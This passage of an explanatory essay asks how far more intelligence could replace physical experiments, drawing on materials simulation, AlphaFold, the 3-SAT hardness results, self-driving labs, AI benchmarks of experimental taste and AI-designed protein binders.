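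Most calculations of this kind use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, regardless of the number of electrons, so the ten-point grid needs 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. A program starts with a guess for the density, calculates the average field it creates, solves for each electron separately in that field, and repeats with the new density until the density stops changing.

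Density functional theory (DFT) is exact in principle, but one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula. It has to cover all the complicated ways in which electrons avoid one another. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if it belonged to a uniform gas of electrons.

The GW method is more accurate than DFT. It usually starts from a DFT result and corrects the energy needed to add or remove an electron. G describes how the electron moves, and W describes its repulsion from the others after they have shifted to make room for it. Computing time grows roughly as N³ for DFT and N⁴ for GW. titotal supposes that a 128-core computer takes one minute to run DFT on a crystal with 100 valence electrons, the outer electrons that form bonds.

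| Valence electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

These times are illustrations, since titotal considers only how each method's computing time grows with the number of electrons. But that growth matters most for large systems. A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten times as many electrons with DFT in the same time, but only 5.6 times as many with GW.

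The accuracy figures in titotal's example come from a comparison published in 2006. LDA was often wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 11 percent for zinc oxide and 8 percent for diamond. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error within 1 percent.

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared band gaps predicted by several versions of GW and two of the best density functionals with measured values. On the 94 materials with results from every method, the best version of GW had an average error of about 0.3 eV, and the two functionals had average errors of 0.58 and 0.82 eV. The GW calculations took several million processor-hours in total, and the most demanding versions were practical only for crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating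 unit.

For diamond, the most advanced version of the calculation gave a band gap of 5.64 eV against a measured 5.5 eV, an error of under 3 percent. The close match was partly luck, because the calculation left out atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error in the opposite direction nearly canceled the effect of that omission.

Sometimes the experimental value was probably wrong. One laboratory had reported a band gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, while the calculation gave 3.98 eV. A later experiment found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and Großmann and colleagues think the first laboratory had measured a different, larger gap in the same material. A good simulation can therefore expose a misread experiment, although in this case it took another experiment to confirm the error.

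Published measurements may also vary too much to check whether a prediction meets the 1 percent target. For *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) collected measured band gaps for 752 materials. Where a material had several published values, the highest and lowest typically differed by 0.2 eV, or about 9 percent of the median gap.

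### Learned shortcuts

Carvalho and colleagues used their collection to train a neural network to predict how far a DFT calculation would be from the measured value. On materials the network had not seen, its corrections roughly halved the average error of a fast functional, to 0.47 eV. On an especially accurate benchmark, the corrected results had about 1.5 times the error of a calculation that needs a thousand times as much computation. The network saves computing time by drawing on measurements that laboratories had already made. The quality of those measurements mattered more than their number, since a network trained on a larger but less reliable collection performed worse.

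Other models learn from calculations instead of measurements. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, trained a stand-in for a simplified form of GW on sheet-like materials a few atoms thick. After an ordinary DFT calculation, their model takes about 3 seconds on one node of graphics processors, while the direct calculation takes 42 minutes on 256 conventional ones. The model's results differ from the GW calculation by 0.029 eV on average, but this figure doesn't measure its accuracy for real materials, because a model trained this way also learns any errors in the method it imitates.

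titotal raised this objection to machine learning in general, but allowed that it might improve the exchange-correlation functional itself. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, did so with a functional called Skala. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from wavefunction calculations much more accurate than DFT. Such calculations are too expensive for large molecules, but Skala can apply what it has learned from small ones at the ordinary cost of DFT. Its error on a standard set of chemistry tests is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more expensive functionals in the comparison.

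Skala is good evidence for the view that thought can replace experiment, because its training needed almost no new laboratory work. Its training data were calculated from known physical laws, which took a lot of computing. Across chemistry as a whole, it has not yet reached the usual standard for predicting laboratory results, an error below about 1 kcal/mol. The standard is so strict because small errors in energy can greatly change predictions such as reaction rates. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 2.8 kcal/mol changes it more than a hundredfold.

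A third kind of model, the learned interatomic potential, leaves out the electrons. It uses the positions of the atoms to predict their energy and the forces on them, so a program can simulate their motion. In *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, Husistein and Reiher (2026) timed one step of a calculation on naphthalene. It took 29 seconds with DFT and between 0.03 and 0.5 seconds with nine learned potentials on the same processor. One recent family of models, trained on half a billion structures calculated with DFT, works across many kinds of chemistry without further training. Husistein and Reiher expect such models to replace DFT as the standard method for this purpose within a decade.

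The models are less reliable outside the conditions they were trained on. Some early ones, trained mostly on the interiors of solids, predicted the energies of surfaces poorly. The potentials in *ILMlip* (2026) predict the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 °C, which is impressive for a general-purpose model but too inaccurate for choosing a solder that must melt at 180 °C. They also underestimate the densities of molten alkali chlorides by 11 to 18 percent.

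### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. One way to find the shape is to simulate every atom as the chain folds. In 2011 researchers did this for twelve small proteins on Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose, but most proteins are larger and fold too slowly for this approach.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure without simulating most of the physics of folding. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together as proteins evolve, they are probably next to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns learned from known structures to predict the position of each atom. In a contest that year on structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, its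 typical error for the protein's backbone was under one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three ångströms for the next best entry.

Yudkowsky has cited AlphaFold in reply to critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. The reply is fair, because AlphaFold made its predictions without the exact simulation that the critics assumed was necessary.

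AlphaFold needed a great deal of laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories around the world had been filling since 1971. Kohli (2026), who started the science program at DeepMind, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure could take years of work and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the training structures would have cost $17 billion. Kohli gives this rich supply of data as one reason protein folding suited AI.

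In return, scientists now have predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data. A better learner might have needed fewer examples, but nobody knows how few would have been enough. A field without a similar collection can't use the same method until someone creates one, either by experiment or, as with Skala, by accurate calculation. Biologists also want to know more than a protein's shape, and Kohli lists how proteins move and what they do as open research questions.

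DeepMind's materials model, GNoME, learned from about 20,000 stable materials found by experiment and 28,000 found by calculation. It predicted that 380,000 new materials would be stable. Laboratories still have to make the promising ones and test whether they are useful.

### Good enough to choose a design

A simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed without being exact. Materials scientists often begin with thousands of candidates, use a rough calculation to discard nine-tenths of them, and then apply a slower one to the rest. Three such rounds would reduce 10,000 candidates to ten, few enough for a laboratory to make them all. It doesn't matter much if the calculated band gaps are 10 percent off, as long as the good candidates survive.

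Defenders of simulation add that a designer can leave a margin for error. If a calculation might misjudge the strength of a chemical bond by 5 percent, the design can allow for an error of 10 percent. The designer can also avoid materials whose behavior is hard to calculate, much as a bridge engineer prefers ordinary steel to an unfamiliar alloy. An AI would only have to predict the behavior of the machine it decided to build. This is a strong reply to the argument that an AI could not design anything without testing it because some systems are impossible to calculate.

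Designers can allow for simulation errors by adding a safety margin, but this works better for some properties than for others. It is easy to make a beam thicker than necessary, but a catalyst is useful because it speeds up one reaction more than its rivals, and small errors in the calculated energies can change which reaction is predicted to be faster. Some useful machines may not have an easily simulated version. Designers also need to know how large the errors might be, and Husistein and Reiher note that most general-purpose learned potentials lack a built-in estimate of their uncertainty.

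The risk of error also grows with the number of new parts in a design. If a machine has 20 new parts and each has a 95 percent chance of working as simulated, the chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Backup parts could improve those odds, but the usual remedy is to build each part, see which ones fail and fix them. Luise and colleagues write that screening by simulation often sends too many candidates to the laboratory and that a large fraction fail there. Simulation has greatly reduced the number of tests in such work but has not eliminated them.

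### Unknown starting conditions and chaos

Even a perfect simulator would need an accurate description of what it was simulating. titotal points out that nobody can calculate the exact properties of "a block of silicon" without knowing its temperature, its impurities and whether its atoms form a regular crystal. Adding just one phosphorus atom for every fifty million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity tens of thousands of times better. If the available data fit both a pure block and a slightly impure one, this is the identifiability problem again, and someone has to measure the block because more computing can't determine which it is.

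In a chaotic system, even measuring it is not enough for long. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. After t days, an initial error e₀ has grown to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely delays the point at which the forecast becomes useless by 2 × log₂10 ≈ 6.6 days. A thousandfold improvement delays it by about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is probably smaller, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Greater precision also requires more satellites, balloons and ground stations. In recent years neural networks trained on decades of weather records have matched or beaten the best conventional forecasts with far less computing, but they still start from imperfect measurements.

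Chaos hinders engineering less than it hinders exact prediction. A pilot can land in gusty wind without predicting each gust, by watching how the plane moves and correcting it. A designer can likewise avoid relying on chaotic behavior, or calculate the range of likely outcomes and choose a design that works for all of them. But corrections require sensors and controls where the system operates. Even the range of outcomes can be hard to calculate for a quantum system, since that may require a wavefunction that takes too much computing power to calculate.

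### Computational hardness after October 2026

Some skeptics go further and argue that certain calculations are beyond any intelligence because every possible method takes too long. The standard example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The task is to find out whether any assignment of the variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Many problems in scheduling, routing and design translate into 3-SAT, so a fast method for it would also solve them quickly.

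Nobody has proved that 3-SAT has no fast method, which would settle the famous P versus NP question. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers used it to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that take

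2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the time is no longer quite exponential. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the result well beyond 3-SAT. If a computer can check a proposed answer to a problem in t steps, it can find an answer in slightly less than exponential time in t.

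The refutation has no practical effect yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates that, in the most favorable case and after several improvements, a puzzle needs about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or 10¹²⁶, before the new method beats the best older ones. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) reports that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves its best bound tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions.

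Earlier, less celebrated work saved far more time on puzzles of realistic size. The best older algorithm takes roughly 1.307ⁿ steps for a puzzle with n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment.

The theory has also changed less than the headlines suggested. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of the old hardness results still hold under a weaker assumption from 1990, with very slightly smaller exponents. The assumption is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. For some problems, even the slight speedup may not be possible. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which all the chosen points of a network must be connected to one another,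 and finds no evident way to apply the new algorithms to them.

Still, the refutation should make people more cautious about claiming that no intelligence could compute something. Anyone who had said in September 2026 that no mind could solve 3-SAT in subexponential time would have been relying on a respected conjecture that was false.

A more basic weakness of arguments from hardness is that they usually concern the worst cases. Finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is as hard as 3-SAT, even in a simplified model that places amino acids on a grid. Yet many real proteins fold in milliseconds, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of a great many proteins. Evolution favored chains that fold reliably, and an AI could likewise choose designs whose behavior is easy to calculate. A proof of worst-case hardness gives little evidence about whether such designs exist.

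### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in September 1992, after 1,054 tests. For more than thirty years afterwards, its weapons laboratories instead used computer simulations, inspections of aging parts and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether its warheads would still work.

The old nuclear tests remained essential because scientists adjust uncertain parts of their models until they reproduce what instruments recorded in past explosions. The warheads are also mostly refurbished versions of designs that were tested successfully before 1992, so the models mainly have to predict the effects of age and small changes. That is much easier than predicting whether a new kind of weapon will work on its first try.

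The program also needed expensive new facilities. The supercomputer El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost about $600 million. The National Ignition Facility, at the same laboratory, cost about $3.5 billion. It fires 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel, which lets scientists check their models at temperatures and pressures similar to those in a weapon.

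Simulations led scientists at Livermore to expect that their lasers would achieve ignition by 2012, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the beams delivered. Ignition took until December 2022 and many more experiments. The simulations were among the best funded in the world, but they were wrong about the fuel capsule, which was a couple of millimeters wide, because nobody had tested the models under quite those conditions. A more intelligent team might have needed fewer attempts. But the people who gave up nuclear test explosions did not save capital, because they spent billions of dollars on computers and other kinds of experiment.

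### Robots that practice in simulation

Robotics is a more favorable case, because mistakes do little harm and the physics is mostly familiar. A robot that learns to walk by trial and error has to fall many times, and in a simulator thousands of virtual copies can fall at once without breaking anything. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the controllers then worked on real robots.

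A controller trained in simulation can work on a real robot even if the simulator does not match the robot exactly. Engineers vary the simulated friction, weights and strength of sudden pushes during training, so the controller learns to handle a range of possible robots, and the real one only has to fall within that range. This is an example of designing something that works whichever theory is true, and it needs much less data than finding the exact values.

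Training in simulation becomes less effective for fast, athletic movements, where small differences between the simulator and the real robot matter more. *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy human movements such as jumps and kicks. The researchers then recorded the real robot attempting them, trained a second model to correct for these differences, and used it to continue the training in simulation. The robot's movements became noticeably more accurate. Collecting the recordings overheated the motors and damaged two robots.

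## Choosing better experiments so that fewer are needed

When neither existing data nor a simulation settles a question, someone has to run an experiment. Some experiments are far more informative than others, so a researcher who chooses well needs fewer of them. Information theory limits how many experiments even perfect choices could avoid, and since 2025 several groups have measured how well AI systems choose.

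### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of an experiment is how much it should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a researcher gives each hypothesis θ a probability P(θ), the entropy in bits is

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) · log₂ P(θ).

For N equally likely hypotheses this equals log₂ N. If experiment a has possible results y, its expected information gain is

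EIG(a) = H(θ) − Σ P(y|a) · H(θ|y, a).

The second term is the average uncertainty that remains after the result comes in. The same quantity can also be written in terms of the result:

EIG(a) = H(y|a) − Σ P(θ) · H(y|θ, a).

The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true. The researcher learns little from an experiment if its result is easy to predict, because the first term is then small. The researcher also learns little if the result is unpredictable mostly due to noise, because the two terms are then almost equal.

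Laboratories also care about cost and danger. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a scoring rule for choosing the next experiment. The score is the practical value of the result plus a weighted expected information gain, minus weighted terms for cost and risk. A researcher with little money would give cost a large weight, and might prefer a cheap test expected to yield half a bit of information to an expensive one expected to yield two bits.

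### One bad vial in a thousand

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 vials is contaminated and nobody has any idea which. Testing them one at a time takes up to 999 tests, and about 500 on average. The first test almost always comes back clean, so it provides about 0.011 bits of information. A test on a mixture of drops from 500 vials has an even chance of coming back positive, so it provides a full bit.

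Ten tests on mixtures are enough to find one bad vial among 1,000, and they can all run at once. Each vial gets a number from 0 to 999, written in binary with ten digits. The first pool gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. The test results, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, give the bad vial's number in binary. If vial 613 (1001100101 in binary) is bad, pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 test positive and the rest test negative.

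Ten tests is also the minimum that guarantees finding the vial, however intelligent the experimenter, because nine yes-or-no results have only 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, too few to distinguish 1,000 vials. Noise raises the minimum. Identifying one vial in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits of information, and a test that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so finding the vial reliably takes at least 19 tests.

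This hundredfold saving depends on knowing beforehand that only one vial is contaminated and that the test can still detect the contamination after about 500 clean drops have diluted it. If vials 1 and 2 were both contaminated, the results would point to vial 3, which is clean.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar method, which is to run many complicated tests at once and accept data that are hard to interpret. This is worthwhile if thinking takes fewer resources than testing. They also imagine ordering a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug an AI wants to make, instead of placing a separate order for each. Pooling drugs this way is harder than pooling the vials, because drugs can interact with one another or poison the cell that makes them. An AI would need to know roughly how they interact before it could separate their effects in the results.

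### TasteVal

Few scientific questions come with a complete list of equally likely answers, so it is usually impossible to calculate how far a researcher is from the minimum number of experiments. Comparing an AI with human experts is easier. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes this comparison for AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. It is designed to measure experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results.

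To separate this skill from programming ability, they divided the work between two roles. The Researcher, either a human expert or the AI model under evaluation, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always the same AI model, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU) and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Nobody tells the Coder whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of GPU time, not counting the computing a model uses for its own thinking.

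The eight tasks are new problems in areas such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, paid them to read the literature first, and had at least two of them attempt each task. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the experimental compute the baseline needed to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

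Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because, on this measure, doubling taste counts as much as doubling hardware speed.

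The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Their improvement over a weak starting solution has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. A likely reason is that scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off, so a small improvement in the final score can look like a large saving in experiments. For example, if each doubling of compute adds one point, a model that finishes one point above the experts must have passed their final score with half the compute.

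Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to improve experiments through more thinking. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It wrote down predictions, set conditions for stopping a failing run and read more of the literature. It was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, at a total cost 53 percent higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

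A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. A naive guess that the next score will equal the last has some error, part of which is unavoidable because of random variation. On 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, models had eliminated about half of the avoidable part. At the current rate, they would eliminate 90 percent of it in about 2030. Even a perfect predictor of this kind would only let researchers skip experiments whose results follow from what is already known.

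The strongest human experts were still better at an important part of the job, telling real improvements from noise. In their first experiment they measured how much scores varied by chance, and afterwards they ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

The tasks also suit an AI better than most research does. Scoring a solution usually takes under ten minutes and involves little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Biologists almost never get a reliable score within ten minutes, so the 2.3 probably overstates what the same model could save in a biology laboratory.

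### Choosing before any results arrive

A TasteVal researcher starts with a fixed problem and learns from each result. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose experiments without either advantage. Six leading models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once alone and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the agent ranked its five proposals and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the agent had set. Other AI models then tried to run all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

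Kanke scored the agents' forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while always predicting the average pass rate for such experiments would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so the agents' own work on the problem had not measurably improved their forecasts.

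The rankings were even less useful. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write down the obvious ideas first.

Kanke did not compare the agents with human experts, and the agents knew that every proposal would be run, so they had little reason to rank the proposals carefully. The results are still consistent with TasteVal's. Current models seem to save experiments mainly by responding well to results, and there is much less evidence that they choose the first experiment well.

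### Heating an unknown material

To calculate an experiment's expected information gain, a researcher needs a list of hypotheses and a prediction of what the experiment would show under each one. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the calculation can favor the wrong experiment, which is a serious problem in laboratory work.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, presents a benchmark for this problem. An AI agent has to estimate three properties of a plate of unknown material, such as how easily heat flows through it, by heating the front and recording how the plate's temperature changes. The agent starts with the results of one experiment and may design four more, choosing how strongly and how long to heat the plate and where to put the thermometers. It also gets a simulator to fit to the data. For each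 property, it must report a value and a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. The plate is itself a simulation, more detailed than the one the agent gets, so the true values are known exactly.

In some tasks the agent's simulator leaves out real physics. The plate may contain a glued joint, lose heat through its sides, or conduct heat better as it gets hotter. The simulator can usually still fit the data quite well, but the fitted values are wrong. On these tasks, seven of the nine models at their default settings gave ranges that contained the true value only 20 to 62 percent of the time. The figure was 94 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 99 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

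Astra and Fable succeeded mainly by choosing experiments in which the simulator's mistake did not matter. The task asks for a plate's conductivity at room temperature. If the plate conducts better when hot, strong heating reveals its conductivity at high temperature instead. Gentle heating keeps the whole plate near room temperature, where the simulator is almost right. Someone who trusted the simulator would probably choose strong heating, because it gives a larger signal relative to the thermometer's noise and so appears to provide more information.

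Astra ran an experiment at half power or less in 70 percent of these tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so in 8 percent. Both could run the same number of experiments, but Astra's typical error was about 0.2 percent and Opus's was about 17 percent. Astra often got the right value without identifying what was wrong with the simulator. Like the engineers who vary friction when they train a robot, it did not need to determine which hypothesis was true.

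More thinking could partly make up for worse experiments. In one example, the true conductivity was 0.70. Opus heated the plate hard each time and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Extending the trend in its own results back to zero heating would have given 0.71. At its two highest reasoning settings, Opus's ranges contained the true value at least 93 percent of the time, even though it still rarely heated gently. It did this by working out which of its data were reliable, and wrote 13 to 22 times as much text as before.

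Writing more text did not help every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about as much as Opus did at its highest setting but was right only 38 percent of the time. Telling a model what to do was not enough either. When Weston and colleagues described Astra's strategy to Opus, its typical error fell 2.5-fold, but it also gave narrower ranges, so the ranges still often missed the true value.

### Self-driving laboratories

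A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments in an automatic loop. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, the software represents what is known so far, selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the equipment to carry out, then analyzes the result and updates its model. Most such laboratories look for the best recipe for something, such as a metal film that conducts well.

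The software usually chooses the next recipe by Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how well each untried recipe will work, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks a recipe that either has a good predicted result or is uncertain enough that it could turn out well.

For *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected measurements of how many experiments this saves. They define the acceleration factor as

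AF = n_ref / n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the software needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number a simpler method needs. Reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factor of 100 comes from a study of metal films that compared the software with random choice, using a model built from laboratory data. Only seven of the 33 factors come from comparisons that used new physical experiments.

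Random choice is a weak baseline, because chemists don't choose experiments at random. It takes 69 random experiments to have an even chance of finding a recipe in the best 1 percent (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). The few comparisons with people show smaller savings. In a simple search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder test, 50 expert chemists and the software each tried to raise the yield of a reaction by adjusting ten variables. The chemists were 15 percent ahead over the first five experiments, presumably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry. The software had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

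The advantage grows with the number of variables, since people and simple methods search large spaces poorly. It shrinks as a search goes on, and a laboratory that will eventually test most of the possible recipes gains little from testing them in a clever order. Adesiji and colleagues found in simulations that the software needs more experiments when the good recipes occupy a narrower peak, and many more when the measurements are also noisy. In the extreme case, where one recipe works and all the others fail equally badly, each failure gives almost no information about where to look next. The search is then like testing vials one at a time, but unlike vials, recipes usually can't be pooled and tested together.

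Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses no information about chemistry beyond the numbers it receives. Language models can add information from the text they were trained on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells for a robotic laboratory in Boston. A program checked that the equipment could run each design, robots carried it out, and the results went back to GPT-5. The yield rose by 27 percent, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter, and the cost of the chemicals fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show how many experiments GPT-5 saved. The work also depended on the robotic laboratory, which Ginkgo had already paid for.

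### Proteins designed by AI

The experiments saved are easier to count in protein design. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and designers try to invent small proteins, called binders, that do the same. According to *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders for a target protein, whereas recent methods find them among tens or hundreds.

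The saving in work is smaller than those numbers suggest, because laboratories screened the 100,000 designs together in a pool. Each yeast cell carried a different design, and the laboratories picked out the cells that stuck to the target. Even so, a laboratory that can order 30 designs from a contractor no longer has to build and sort such a pool.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose language models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The laboratory results appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five target proteins, and specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.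 The original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the specialized design models, reported a success rate of 19 percent. OpenAI did better when it redesigned parts of the sequences of antibodies that already worked. Of the altered nanobodies (small antibodies), 70 percent bound, as did 66 percent of the altered fragments of therapeutic antibodies.

If each design succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tests is

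1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10.9 percent of designs bind, a laboratory needs 26 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder. If only one design in 10,000 worked, it would need about 30,000. Each test at the higher hit rate also provides more information, about 0.5 bits on average, which is over 300 times as much as at the lower rate. But even at the higher rate, the designer can't tell beforehand which designs will bind, and about 89 percent of designs fail.

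Developers of other systems have reported higher rates. Latent Labs, which makes a design model, reports in *Latent-X* (2025) that over 90 percent of its designs in one class of small ring-shaped molecules bound their targets. In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of binders that two Claude models designed with no human help beyond a long set of general instructions. Claude chose the binding site on each target, ran openly available design programs and ranked 30 designs per target in each project. On the 15 targets with usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound. The rate was 49 percent among the designs Claude ranked first.

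At 27 percent, the formula gives a 95 percent chance of success after only ten tests. But it assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, which is far from true. For TREM2, a protein from immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, while for MBP, a bacterial protein, none of 90 did. If every design had a 27 percent chance, the probability of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Shanehsazzadeh found that the computer scores could not have been used to predict this, since the designs for MBP scored only slightly lower than those for targets where most designs worked. Someone who needs a binder for one particular protein may therefore get it in the first five tests or not at all, and can only find out by testing.

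Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. The molecule has to bind tightly enough, avoid binding to other proteins, survive in the body, and change the course of a disease without poisoning the patient. So far, AI design has mostly reduced the need for early tests, which are relatively quick and cheap. The later tests in animals and people cost far more.

### Space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares give the careful design of space probes as one example of thought replacing expensive tests. They add that the designers fit in as many experiments as they can, using general-purpose instruments that they control from Earth. A scientist with a new idea can then try it without waiting for another spacecraft, so the same capital produces more experiments.

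The argument about careful design is weaker, because engineers test probes before launch. They shake spacecraft on vibration tables, blast them with sound as loud as a rocket's, and run them for weeks in cold vacuum chambers. The James Webb Space Telescope, which orbits too far away for a repair mission, spent about 100 days in such a chamber in Houston in 2017. The next year, after a test that imitated the noise of launch, engineers found that screws and washers had come off the cover of its sunshield. The telescope's designers had been about as careful as people can be and had spent billions of dollars, but they discovered the loose screws only through the test.

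Some of these tests are themselves expensive flights. In 2014 and 2015, NASA tested a large new parachute for Mars landings by opening it at supersonic speed high above the Pacific, and it tore both times. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, NASA used rockets to test its parachute three times in the thin air of the upper atmosphere. Because a failure on Mars is so expensive, engineers thought harder, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they also ran more tests on Earth.

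Better thinking could have saved some missions. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of its thrusters in imperial units and another expected metric ones. A superintelligence could have found that mistake by reading the code. But reading code doesn't reveal a badly fastened screw, and predicting how a new parachute will tear requires an accurate model of the fabric at supersonic speed, which engineers get by testing parachutes.

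## Waiting for results: how far research can be hurried

A well-chosen experiment still takes time to run. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than any human has to wait as long as everyone else for a cell culture to grow. The speedup from greater intelligence depends on how much of a project is spent waiting and on whether more thought can shorten the wait.

### Amdahl's law

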